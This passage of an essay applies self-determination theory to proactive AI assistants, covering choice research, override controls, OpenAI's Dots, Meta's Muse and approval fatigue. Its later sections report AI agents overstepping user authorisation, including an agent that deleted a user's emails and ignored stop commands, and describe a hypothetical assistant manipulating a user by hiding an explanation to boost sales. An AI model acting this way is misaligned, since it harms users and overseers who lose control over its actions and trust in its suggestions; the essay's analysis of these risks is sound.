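This is good evidence that chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while, but weaker evidence that they satisfy relatedness, because lonely people may be settling for a substitute. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which, for some people, investing in an AI companion took time and energy away from other people. But that can happen only if the user has other people to spend time with. Taking the chatbot away from a housebound user with no family might not protect any relationships, and taking it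 away from a shy user might even remove a way to practise talking to people.

### Refusals and replacements

Even if artificial company is good for some users, an assistant should be just as warm when they refuse its help as when they accept it. After the analyst undoes the rewrite, the assistant should be as friendly the next morning as it would have been if she had kept it. It shouldn't become noticeably warmer when she accepts help, either, because then its ordinary manner will start to feel like disapproval. A developer could check this by comparing the assistant's messages after users accept and refuse the same suggestion. When she says goodbye, the assistant can tell her that her last changes haven't saved, but it should say so directly instead of hinting that there is one more thing.

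If help would replace contact with a person, the assistant needs the user's own endorsement, not just her lack of objection. An isolated user can endorse a companion app, but not if she stays only because it pleads with her. Suppose the analyst rings the manager at Elm Street every month for the bed numbers, and the assistant finds that it can take them from a shared spreadsheet. The call may be a chore she would love to drop, or it may be the only time the two of them talk. The assistant can't tell which from her calendar, which shows only 20 minutes spent on getting one number. It should tell her that the figures are available and leave the call in her calendar unless she decides to drop it. If she does, it shouldn't nag her about keeping in touch, because that would also be putting pressure on her.

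## Does having a choice amount to autonomy?

The assistant gives the analyst a choice if it leaves the Elm Street call in her calendar until she decides to drop it. But under SDT, people can willingly let someone else decide, and they can be made to choose against their will. So letting a user choose doesn't always support her autonomy, and a user who decides everything herself isn't necessarily as autonomous as she could be.

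### Willing dependence

Chirkov and Ryan (2001) distinguish autonomy, which "concerns volition", from independence, which "concerns nonreliance on others". The analyst can have either without the other. When she hands her 300 expense lines to the assistant because she is sick of labelling, she depends on it but still acts autonomously. If her manager took the assistant away so she would learn to cope alone, she would become more independent and less autonomous.

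She can also have too many decisions to make. Suppose the assistant suggests a hostel for each of the 300 expense lines and waits for her to approve it. At five seconds a line, this takes 25 minutes. If she never wanted to make those decisions, she may feel as controlled as if someone had ordered her to do the labelling.

Calvo, Peters and colleagues, in *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems* (2020), make a similar point about technology in general: people may object to having to keep control as well as to giving it up. Under their working definition, a user is autonomous when she feels willing and endorses what she is doing, is free of pressure and compulsion, and is not being deceived or deliberately misinformed. The four authors, who include Ryan, offer this definition as a starting point.

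Other researchers who draw on SDT have read it more simply. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, reports that the theory defines autonomy as having flexibility and control over processes and outcomes. By that definition, the 300 approvals would be a success.

### What choice does to motivation

*The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) combined 41 studies that compared people who had a choice with people who didn't. Across 46 samples, choice increased intrinsic motivation (*d* = 0.30, or 0.36 in a model that lets the true effect vary between studies). At 0.30, about 62% of people with a choice would be more motivated than the average person without one. Choice also made people feel more competent (*d* = 0.59), but it didn't significantly improve their learning.

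The average hides a lot of variation. The table uses the simpler model, which assumes one true effect within each row.

| Kind of choice or situation | Samples | Effect on intrinsic motivation (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between activities | 11 | 0.16 |
| Choosing between versions of a task | 8 | 0.27 |
| Choosing something that affects learning | 9 | 0.24 |
| Choosing something that doesn't affect learning | 8 | 0.59 |
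| Making one choice | 21 | 0.21 |
| Making two to four choices | 12 | 0.61 |
| Making five or more choices | 12 | 0.32 |
| No reward for the task | 40 | 0.35 |
| A reward unrelated to the choice | 5 | −0.01 |
| Adults | 33 | 0.25 |
| Children | 13 | 0.55 |

The result for rewards fits SDT well. People who could choose but also received a separate reward were no more motivated than people without a choice, as you would expect if the reward made the whole situation feel controlling. Only five samples tested this, though.

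Trivial choices, such as the icon for a player in a maths game or the music for an aerobics class, had the largest effects. SDT researchers had expected choices to help most when they let people act on their own values or control how they do a task. Patall and colleagues suggest that trivial choices take less effort, or that people use them to express who they are. But the difference may not be real. In the model that lets effects vary between studies, the estimates still differ widely (0.61 for trivial choices against 0.20 to 0.34 for the other kinds), but the difference is no longer statistically significant. The studies of trivial choices also tended to offer more choices and use tighter designs.

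If minor choices do make work more enjoyable, a company could get that benefit by letting the analyst name the assistant and pick its colour, without giving her any say over what it does to her report.

In 10 of the samples, people had a choice in name, but the options were unequal or the experimenter steered them. In a 1977 study by Swann and Pittman, the experimenter told children that they could play any game, but that since they were already sitting in front of the drawing game, they could just play that one. Choice had an effect of 0.20 in these samples, compared with 0.37 in studies that gave people a free choice and then assigned the same options to a comparison group. An assistant that says "You can change this, but I've already set it up for you" steers its user in roughly the same way as that experimenter.

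These effects are probably somewhat overestimated. Published studies found twice the effect of unpublished ones (0.41 against 0.20), and most experiments lasted a single session. For adults, who make up most users of office software, the evidence supports a modest benefit from having some choice, but not a general rule that more choice is better.

### When your mother chooses

A stronger challenge comes from experiments in which some children did best when someone else chose for them. *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (Iyengar and Lepper, 1999) compared Anglo American and Asian American children. In one study, the children solved anagrams from one of six categories, such as animals, food or parties. Some chose the category themselves. The researchers told a second group that the experimenter had chosen it, and a third that their mother had. Another study looked at choices by peers.

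The Anglo American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, and less motivated when anyone else chose, including their mothers. The Asian American children were most motivated when trusted authority figures or peers chose for them.

Two of the effects that Patall and colleagues calculated from this work were 3.97 and 3.42, so far from the rest that they replaced both with 2.74. Effects that large are very rare in psychology, so it would be good to see a replication before relying on the exact numbers. Over the seven samples in which the comparison group believed that someone close to them had chosen, the average effect of personal choice was 0.59 in the model that lets effects vary. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.37 to 1.54, so choosing for yourself could be much better than having someone close to you choose, or somewhat worse.

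If autonomy meant choosing for yourself, these results would suggest that some children don't need it, contrary to SDT's claim that the need is universal. Defenders of SDT can reply that the Asian American children probably endorsed their mothers' choices and so acted willingly. That is plausible, but the motivation scores alone can't confirm it.

Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003), in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*, tested the reply more directly with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They looked at why people followed individualist and collectivist cultural practices, and how far they had made those reasons their own. In all four countries, people with more autonomous reasons reported greater well-being. Someone who puts her family's wishes first because she believes in doing so can be autonomous, while someone who goes her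 own way to avoid being laughed at by her friends may not be. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013), in *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents*, also separate independence from self-endorsement in decisions that teenagers might make alone or with their parents.

The four-country results are correlations, and happy people may describe their reasons more favorably. People also differ in how much they like appeals to personal choice. When Tripathi (2018) asked Indians and Americans to evaluate messages for motivating workers, Indians preferred messages about obligation to messages about personal choice far more than Americans did. Tripathi takes this as reason to doubt that enhancing autonomy is a universally preferred way to motivate people.

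SDT can accommodate this result too, because people can endorse an obligation and because the theory concerns what benefits people, not what they prefer. But if researchers count every case of someone thriving under another person's choice as willing endorsement, no such case could count against the theory. They need to measure endorsement separately, as Chirkov and colleagues did.

Hernandez and Iyengar offer a rival explanation in *What Drives Whom?*. They propose that people from cultures that stress interdependence are more "collectively agentic", meaning that they see the group as the one that acts. On this view, a child whose mother chose has taken part in a choice, so it matters less whether the child would have endorsed it by herself. If someone identifies strongly with her family but privately disagrees with its decision, SDT predicts that her motivation will suffer, while on the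 collective view it might hold up.

On either explanation, trust seems to matter a great deal. The Asian American children responded well to choices made by people they trusted, not to losing the choice itself. The analyst might happily use a template that her team agreed on and resent an identical one that arrived in a software update. It is not at all clear that users see an AI assistant as more like the mother than the experimenter.

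### Who sets the terms?

Research on assistive technology for disabled people has also confused autonomy with independence. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, analysed 90 papers, chosen from 605, on how such technology affects people's social lives. Many of the papers used "autonomy" to mean operating a device without help. In one, Silva and colleagues built a smartwatch system to make children more autonomous. It reduced parents' involvement, even for children who would rather have worked with their parents.

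Jang and colleagues propose a different goal, relational sovereignty, which is a person's recognised authority to decide when to rely on others, on what terms, and what counts as success. "Recognised" means that other people respect the person's decision and the technology supports it. For example, people who stutter may have permission to speak in a video call but still have to fight for the time to do it. Some helped to design features that show when a speaker hasn't finished and briefly stop fluent speakers from jumping back in.

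They treat dependence as a lack of power over the terms, so a person can be dependent even when nobody is helping her. Their framework is mostly about help from people, but it extends fairly naturally to the analyst's software.

| | Someone else sets the terms | She sets the terms and others uphold them |
|---|---|---|
| **She works alone** | Her manager removes the assistant to make her self-reliant | She turns the assistant off for her commentary, and it stays off after updates |
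| **She relies on the assistant** | It formats every report, and she can't change the template | She delegates the labelling and can take it back whenever she likes |

Having a say adds something to felt willingness, because willingness can be a matter of luck. If the fixed template suits the analyst, she uses it gladly, even though nobody would have listened if she had objected. She finds out how little say she had when the charity changes the template. Jang and colleagues think SDT explains volition well but includes too little about power.

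The review is an interpretation of other people's studies, and the first author selected and coded the papers. It doesn't test whether recognised authority improves well-being beyond what volition already does. Still, it gives a useful test of an assistant's settings, which is whether they stay in effect. Team Agent failed this test when it agreed to respond less often but left the user no way to find out whether anything had changed.

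### One assistant in six spheres

An assistant can support autonomy in one part of a user's life and undermine it in another. The METUX model divides the effects of technology into six spheres, and Calvo and colleagues use it to examine YouTube. In the interface, for example, a button that skips back ten seconds supports autonomy, while autoplay undermines it by choosing the next video unless the user has turned it off. The next table applies the model to the analyst's assistant.

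| Sphere | How the assistant could support her autonomy | How it could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption: why she starts using it | She asks for it because reports take up her weekends | The charity tracks who uses it, and she doesn't want to look slow |
| Interface: the controls | She can preview, undo and limit its edits | It rewrites text by default, and the setting is hard to find |
| Task: a single job | It labels expenses that she has no wish to label | It makes her approve and rate every label |
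| Behaviour: the larger activity, here reporting to the trustees | She has more time to work out what the figures mean | Its suggestions draw her towards whatever it can chart easily |
| Life: her life as a whole | She stops working at weekends | Its evening alerts make her feel she has to keep checking |
| Society: everyone else | Small charities can explain their needs to the public | The manager at Elm Street has to fill in a daily form to supply it with data |

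The most direct conflict is between the interface and the task. A designer who looked only at the interface would probably like the 300 approvals, because each has clear accept and reject buttons. But the analyst experiences them as a job she didn't want. If she could check the few lines the assistant is unsure about and then approve the whole batch, she would make fewer decisions and probably have more autonomy.

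A technology's effects on other parts of a user's life may take weeks to appear. Calvo and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Kerner and Goodyear in which adolescents wore fitness trackers for eight weeks. The adolescents' need satisfaction and autonomous motivation fell, and in focus groups they said that competition, guilt and pressure had motivated them for short periods. A test of how the tracker's buttons worked could have missed these effects.

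The social sphere includes people who never agreed to use the assistant. The form at Elm Street may save the analyst an hour a month but add two hours to the manager's work, and no setting on the analyst's computer gives the manager a say.

METUX helps a designer find these conflicts but doesn't provide a way to resolve them. Adding up the supportive and undermining entries would be a mistake, because they aren't equally important. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which restricting someone's religion is a serious matter but making her stop at red lights hardly violates her autonomy. By the same reasoning, it matters much less if an assistant fixes the analyst's margins without asking than if it steers what she tells the trustees about homelessness.

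### The contented but manipulated user

Suppose the company behind the assistant also sells a service that charts local demand for housing, and has trained the assistant to increase sales of that service. When the number of hostel beds falls, the assistant suggests three explanations that the service could illustrate, but not the repairs at Elm Street, which caused most of the fall. The analyst chooses "lower demand", writes a good paragraph about it and recommends that the charity subscribe. She enjoys the work, feels that the report is hers, and hasn't pressed undo since the spring.

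A contented but manipulated user would honestly report high volition on a questionnaire. This is a problem for Varshney's proposal to measure how well a system respects autonomy by giving its users the Index of Autonomous Functioning and averaging their scores. The index covers how far people act in line with their values, take an interest in their own experience and resist control, and a population of such users might score well on it. Bradshaw and Ryan, in *Autonomy Deeply Considered*, defend short self-report measures as often effective but acknowledge that they can't capture everything SDT means by autonomy.

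Calvo and colleagues discuss a similar case. A YouTube user who doesn't know that the recommendations give a skewed picture "is likely to feel highly autonomous". She meets their conditions about willingness and pressure but arguably not the one about deception, because the system hides information that might change her mind. They doubt that YouTube's developers meant to push anyone towards extreme views. But they note that developers have to define an algorithm's goal mathematically, so outsiders can ask how pursuing that goal will affect users even if they can't prove what anyone intended. Likewise, the company in the example may have asked only for more sales, without anyone deciding to leave out the repairs.

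Many philosophers would also deny that the analyst is autonomous, for two reasons. The first is authenticity, which requires that a person's values, beliefs and motives be her own in some important sense and not the product of manipulation. The analyst's belief about demand comes from a rigged list. The second is agency, which requires that she have worthwhile options and the ability to act on them. The true explanation wasn't on the analyst's list.

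Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive authentic. On procedural accounts, such as Harry Frankfurt's and Gerald Dworkin's, authenticity depends on whether the person reflects on the motive and identifies with it. This is close to SDT's idea of integrated regulation. John Christman adds that she must be able to accept the motive knowing how she acquired it, and that nothing may distort her reflection. Substantive accounts also require certain values or attitudes, such as a minimum of self-respect.

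The accounts agree about easy cases and come apart in others.

| Case | Felt volition | Calvo and colleagues' definition | Authenticity | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gladly delegates the labelling and can take it back | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| She has to approve all 300 labels against her will | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Her values are still her own | She has options, but not the one she wants |
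| She endorses the only template available | Autonomous | Autonomous | Depends on how she came to endorse it | Not autonomous |
| She is content but manipulated | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Doubtful, because the best option is missing |

An obvious test for the manipulated analyst is to tell her how the assistant chose its three explanations. If she was angry, then she had never endorsed what was really happening. If she shrugged and said that the charity needed the charts anyway, her endorsement would look more solid. This test fits SDT, since Calvo and colleagues describe autonomous actions as those a person endorses or would endorse.

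But someone whom manipulation has changed more deeply can pass the test. People adapt their preferences to their options, as the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Software may encourage this. Adomavicius and colleagues found in 2013 that an algorithm's recommendations influenced how people rated videos. After two years with the assistant, the analyst might sincerely think that causes without a chart aren't worth mentioning. She would then shrug when she learned the truth, partly because the assistant had shaped her view. Christman could still object, because his account considers how she came to think this way.

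Taken too far, that objection would count against nearly every preference, since outside influences shape everyone's values. A good manager could also have taught her to like charts. The difference seems to be that the manager could have explained why charts help and answered her objections, while the assistant's influence depended on her not knowing about it.

It's less clear that the deception harms her in SDT's sense. As with the silently corrected formula, the theory gives little reason to expect her motivation to suffer while she is unaware of it. So SDT's defenders must either say that a deceived user can have all the autonomy she needs, or add a condition that doesn't concern her experience, as Calvo and colleagues do. Adding the condition seems better, but then the objection to deceiving her doesn't rest on evidence about well-being, and would stand even if a study found deceived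 users to be perfectly happy.

### Why an undo button isn't enough

The manipulated analyst can undo every edit, refuse every suggestion and switch the assistant off. These options don't protect her, because she can override only what the assistant has done or proposed, and she doesn't know about the explanation it never showed her. Even when she does see the problem, the penalty for overriding the assistant may be too high for that to be a real option, as with the alert that threatened to lower her accuracy score.

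Using an override doesn't prove autonomy either. The analyst might reject every suggestion because she would be ashamed to need help, which is introjected regulation. Or her manager might require staff to reject one suggestion in ten to prove that they are checking, in which case the log would include overrides that nobody wanted to make.

People who lack autonomy also have many reasons not to press the button. Some don't know that anything has changed, or have adapted to the options they get. Others feel compelled, like the users Calvo and colleagues describe who say they use a technology more than they would like to, and so are already failing to do what they want. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that someone may lack self-respect because she has absorbed other people's view that she can't decide for herself, and so may not think she is entitled to refuse. They also hold that full autonomy has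 to be exercised. If the analyst lets the assistant decide what her reports conclude purely out of habit, she lacks part of that autonomy even though nobody has pressured her.

Yet a user who has gladly delegated a dull job will rarely press undo, and interrupting her to check would annoy her. Her clicks look the same as those of the manipulated analyst. To tell the two users apart, someone would have to show each of them what the assistant leaves out and who profits from its suggestions, give her an easy way to change the arrangement, and see whether she keeps it.

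## What can users of current proactive assistants override?

An easy way to change the arrangement could mean any of several controls. The analyst could refuse the rewrite before it starts, stop it halfway, undo it afterwards, forbid future rewrites, or have the assistant act only when she asks. A product may offer only some of these, and those may not suit the help it gives. For example, an undo button doesn't help once an email has gone to the trustees.

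### Five kinds of override

| Override | What the analyst does | What it protects | What it doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining an offer | Says no to "Shall I rewrite section three?" | Her say over whether this help happens at all | Her time, because she has to answer every offer |
| Stopping an action under way | Halts the rewrite after the first section | Whatever the assistant hasn't reached yet | Anything it changed before she noticed |
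| Undoing a finished action | Restores her own draft | Her work, and her chance to finish it herself | Anything that has left her computer |
| Setting a standing rule | Tells it never to change her commentary | Future drafts, with no further decisions | Cases she didn't think of when she wrote the rule |
| Switching initiative off | Makes it wait for requests | Her attention | The unasked help she would have liked |

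A user can decline or stop a rewrite only if she is there to see it. To protect her draft while she is at lunch, she has to set a standing rule or switch the assistant off before she leaves.

Undoing the rewrite restores her draft, but it won't remove any doubt the smoother version gave her about her ability. If she had been looking forward to working out what the figures meant, she lost that chance when she read the answer.

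A standing rule comes closest to the recognised authority that Jang and colleagues describe, because the user sets the terms once and the software follows them. Turning off the assistant's initiative is the broadest override, but it may not address everything that bothers the user, since an assistant that has stopped making suggestions could still be reading the user's documents.

### What Dots and Muse do unasked

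OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. A dot is an agent inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations. It has its own cloud computer and browser, and users can connect it to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. Meta had launched a similar agent, Muse, a few weeks before Dots.

When the user isn't working with her dot, it reads her connected apps and looks for ways to help. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that OpenAI limits this background research to read-only tools. In one of the company's demonstrations, a dot detects that someone is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. It places the order only after the user picks a meal and approves the details. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot might find that a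 television the user bought has dropped in price by $300, check the shop's policy and start a refund request "once you approve".

In these examples, the dot prepares the work unasked and leaves the last step to the user. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. His approval protected his money and his relationship with the publication, but it may have done less for his pride, because the dot had already found his mistake and prepared the invoice before he could say no. In Harari and Amir's experiment, people found an unasked offer about as threatening as an unasked draft, and the invoice was in effect both.

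Other uses are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* suggests having a dot prepare a presentation and update it as new information comes in. The user has asked for the presentation but not for any particular update. If the analyst had set up her quarterly report this way, a change during lunch would have been part of what she asked for but might still have surprised her.

In marketing material quoted by The National (2026), Meta similarly promises that Muse turns a goal into a plan and "proactively takes tasks off your plate along the way". That could include doing tasks without asking as well as offering to do them, so users' control depends largely on which actions need their approval.

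Some early users have liked the initiative. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) reports having been one of the biggest sceptics of agents, but being "honestly amazed" by a dot's unrequested observations. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, thinks that Muse and Dots both strike a reasonable balance, but warns that users will switch off a service that is too proactive or seems creepy. Both are technology writers who chose to try the products, so their reactions may not be typical. Siegler's warning suggests that the narrower overrides matter because, without them, a user may have to give up all the unrequested help to stop one annoying habit.

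### Who decides what needs approval?

Control over one of OpenAI's dots is divided between the user, OpenAI and sometimes an employer, although *Introducing dots* tells users "You're always in control". The user can write Custom Rules that block an action or make the dot ask first. OpenAI sets some limits itself. For instance, a dot must always leave password changes to the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts.

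Muse can go online or reach the user's other accounts only through a separate Meta system called Sentinel. According to Axios's *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel checks each step that Muse proposes and either lets it through, refuses it or asks the user to approve it. The user can decline only the actions that Sentinel sends her. If Sentinel allows an action she would have refused, she has to stop or undo it.

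An approval can also outlast the task it was given for. Since December, dots have been able to sign in to websites with a user's saved logins. The user approves the sign-in, but the dot stays signed in until the session expires or she clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Suppose the analyst lets her dot into the charity's supplier account to download one receipt. The following week it may still be signed in, and she may have forgotten that she agreed. A Custom Rule could stop it from ordering anything there, but only if she thinks to write one.

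Both products let users stop the assistant. A dot's owner can pause it at any time, and can use an activity view to watch its background work and stop or redirect individual tasks. Techlicious reports that Meta lets users review and revoke the permissions they have given Muse. With any agent of this kind, undoing an action is harder than stopping one. OpenAI's overview of a dot's controls lists choosing what the dot does on its own, reviewing its work, changing its direction and pausing it, none of which reverses a finished action. A user can restore an old version of a presentation but can't unsend an invoice, which is a good reason to require approval for the invoice and not for the slides.

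At work, someone else may decide whether the assistant is available. When OpenAI launched Dots, it left them off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled them. From 18 November, OpenAI made them available by default unless an administrator opted out. Each employee can create one personal dot, so the new default doesn't necessarily give an agent to anyone who doesn't want one. But an employee whose colleagues all have one may find it harder to do without. If she has a dot, pausing it won't stop a colleague's dot from reading the messages she sends that colleague.

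### When approval becomes a chore

If an agent asks people to approve every sensitive step, many who use it to avoid busywork will start approving without reading. Techlicious raises this concern about Muse, noting that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, approved 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

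The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was tired. Suppose the tool asks 100 times and seven of the actions are bad. A programmer who reads every request will approve 93. Another who barely looks and refuses seven more or less at random will also approve 93, but will probably let through six or seven of the bad ones. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have to include some requests that nobody should approve and count how many people approved them.

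Frequent requests for permission can burden even a user who reads each one, as they did the analyst with 300 expense labels to approve. They can also shift blame to the user. If the analyst clicks "Allow" on the fortieth request of the afternoon and the assistant deletes a folder, the log will show that she agreed.

A system like Sentinel can reduce the number of requests a user sees by settling some itself, but then Meta, rather than the user, decides which ones she needs to see. Custom Rules let her decide more of this, but she has to anticipate what problems will arise. SDT gives some reason to prefer rules she can write and change herself, as long as writing them doesn't take too much work. For most people, the best arrangement is probably a sensible default that they can inspect, with their approval required for any action they couldn't reverse.

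### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude are published documents that describe how the companies' models should behave, and both companies use them in training. Neither company presents its document as an application of SDT, but both documents deal with autonomy, dependence and unrequested action.

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, Claude can simply provide code to someone who doesn't want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if she has said she wants to improve. This is close to the idea in Calvo and colleagues' paper that autonomous actions are those a person endorses or would endorse.

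Anthropic's test for acceptable reliance could still conflict with SDT. If a user decided, after careful reflection, to hand over nearly everything she does, her reliance would pass the test, but SDT predicts that she will be worse off if she has too little left to be good at.

In the versions of its Model Spec published in late 2025, OpenAI asks its models to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. This fits the view that an assistant should serve relatedness by protecting a user's relationships rather than replacing them.

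Anthropic asks Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, but not necessarily to fix them. For the analyst's spreadsheet, this favours offering a change and explaining why over making it silently. During long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid needless stops, for example by making its choices easy to reverse, and to save pauses for moments such as just before a destructive action. OpenAI asks its models to stay within an agreed scope, which can specify what side effects the user accepts and when the model should check with her.

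Both companies also forbid manipulation. Anthropic's test is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. The assistant that left the repairs at Elm Street off its list of explanations would fail this test, even though the analyst was content and never pressed undo.

The documents are stricter than SDT about agents that exceed their scope. By OpenAI's standard, such an agent has done something wrong even if the user is delighted with the result. Under SDT, whether the overstep is wrong depends mostly on how it affects the user, so one she gladly endorses may do no harm. The stricter standard seems better for an agent with access to someone's accounts, because the agent can't know beforehand whether she will be happy with what it did.

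Neither document gives the user a control, though. A company can train a model to pause before deleting something, but training doesn't guarantee that it will pause.

### How often agents exceed what users allowed

Researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities tested this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), using 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases. The tasks covered areas such as shopping, travel, finance and office work. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes one of the original cases. A user allowed an agent to consult a developers' forum about an error. The agent posted a message there under the user's name and included sensitive code.

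The researchers ran every task in a sandbox where the agent could take either an authorised or an unauthorised path. They tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents did something the user hadn't authorised in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst.

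| Comparison | Share of runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| The action had direct harmful consequences | 17.9% |
| It had no direct harmful consequences | 20.8% |
| Someone had planted malicious instructions | 17.6% |
| The agent faced only ordinary pressures | 23.5% |
| The agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| It didn't consult the user | 21.6% |

The researchers chose situations that were likely to lead an agent to overstep, so these figures don't mean that one in five everyday tasks goes wrong. They also may not apply to Dots, which run on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and have their own checks. The comparisons are more informative than the total. Agents overstepped about as often when nothing harmful followed as when something did, so a safety test that checks only for harm would miss many of these cases, such as the analyst's rewritten report.

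Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than when someone had planted malicious instructions. SmarterArticles lists vague or conflicting permissions among the triggers, along with something tempting just outside the task. Both are common in offices. If the analyst asks for help with "the report", she may mean two sections or three.

Across the 24 combinations, an agent's capability, measured by how often it completed its task, did not correlate with how often it overstepped. More reasoning had no consistent effect either. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort in all three frameworks, while Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more. Four models are too few to predict much about the next generation, but these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear by itself.

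Agents overstepped about a third less often in runs where they consulted the user. Judging from the overall rate, they consulted the user in only about a third of runs. Since the agents chose when to ask, the lower rate may partly reflect the kinds of task that prompted a question. If asking does reduce overstepping, approval requests protect users as well as tiring them. But one in seven of the runs where the agent asked still included something the user hadn't allowed.

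### An agent that didn't stop

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her real email account. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but this time the agent started deleting emails without waiting for her approval. SmarterArticles reports that the real inbox was much larger, and that the agent apparently lost her instruction when it compressed the emails to fit its working memory.

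Yue told the assistant to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, so she had to run to the computer that it was operating on. When she later asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction.

She nominally had two of the five overrides, a standing rule she had set and a command to stop. Both were messages to the agent, so they worked only if the agent acted on them. She finally stopped it by getting to the machine itself. The apology made no practical difference, much like Team Agent's promise to respond less often.

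A working override therefore has to take effect even when the agent misunderstands or forgets it. If Yue's email account had refused every deletion until she confirmed it, the agent could have forgotten her rule without doing damage. Sentinel and OpenAI's separate check attempt this kind of protection, as does limiting background research to read-only tools. They should work best for rules that software can check mechanically, such as "never delete an email". Rules such as "fix only what I asked you to fix" are harder, because the checking system also has to interpret what the user meant and can make the same mistake as the agent.

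Some damage also can't be undone by a later override. SmarterArticles describes a study of coding agents by Yubin Qu and colleagues. In the study's main example, an agent doing a clean-up job deletes the only copy of a file of login credentials. The user loses such a file unless they override the agent before the deletion or there is a backup.

The analyst could test her assistant before she relies on it. She could tell it never to change her commentary, leave a copy of an old report open with an obvious mistake in the commentary, and check after lunch whether the assistant has changed it. She could also start a harmless task and try to stop it from her phone. But Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks on a small inbox, so the analyst should use a report as long and untidy as the real one.

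## Can the needs be turned into a rule for when help should yield?

A standing rule such as "never change my commentary" covers only what the analyst thought of when she wrote it. For everything else, the assistant needs a way to decide whether to act, ask or keep quiet. Researchers have written rules for this decision since the 1990s, most of which weigh how likely and how bad the possible outcomes are. The simplest way to bring in SDT would be to add frustrating the user's needs to one of these rules as another bad outcome.

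### How sure should the assistant be?

Several recent proposals build on a rule that Eric Horvitz explained in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then wait, ask her, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment for her to check.

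There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the help or doesn't, and the program either acts or waits. Each has a utility *u*, a number for how good the outcome is for her. If *p* is the probability that she wants the help, then:

- acting is worth *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)
- waiting is worth *p* × *u*(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(wait, unwanted)

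Let *G* be how much better acting is than waiting when she wants the help, and *L* how much worse it is when she doesn't. Acting is better when *p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose the assistant could tidy the analyst's summary table. Tidying is worth 10 to her if she wants it and -6 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. The threshold is 6/16, so the assistant should tidy the table whenever the probability that she wants it is above 0.375. At a probability of 0.4, for example, it should tidy the table even though she probably doesn't want it to.

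The threshold depends on the circumstances. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted change does her more harm, so the assistant should be surer before it acts. If she is in a hurry, going without help she wanted might count as a harm of 4, which lowers the threshold to 6/20, or 0.3.

Horvitz also included asking as an option, which usually does less harm than acting when the help is unwanted and slightly less good when it is wanted. If asking is worth 8 when she wants the table tidied and −1 when she doesn't, the assistant should wait when *p* is below 0.11, ask when it is between 0.11 and 0.71, and act without asking when it is above 0.71.

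### A cost of unknown size

The experiments on unasked help suggest that it can harm people in ways beyond the interruption. Let *n* be the loss to the user's autonomy, competence or relatedness from an unrequested act. Subtracting *n* from the payoff of acting gives 10 − *n* if she wanted the help and −6 − *n* if she didn't, so the assistant should act only if the probability that she wants help is above (6 + *n*)/16. With *n* = 4, this threshold rises from 0.375 to 0.625. At a probability of 0.5, counting the needs therefore changes the decision from acting to waiting.

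| Probability that she wants the help | The assistant should act if *n* is below |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 |

So the answer depends on *n*, and SDT doesn't supply a value for it. Its experiments measure differences in questionnaire ratings or in how long people keep doing something. Nobody knows how many minutes of saved work would make up for the increase in self-threat, about a third of a point, that an unrequested draft caused in Harari and Amir's experiment.

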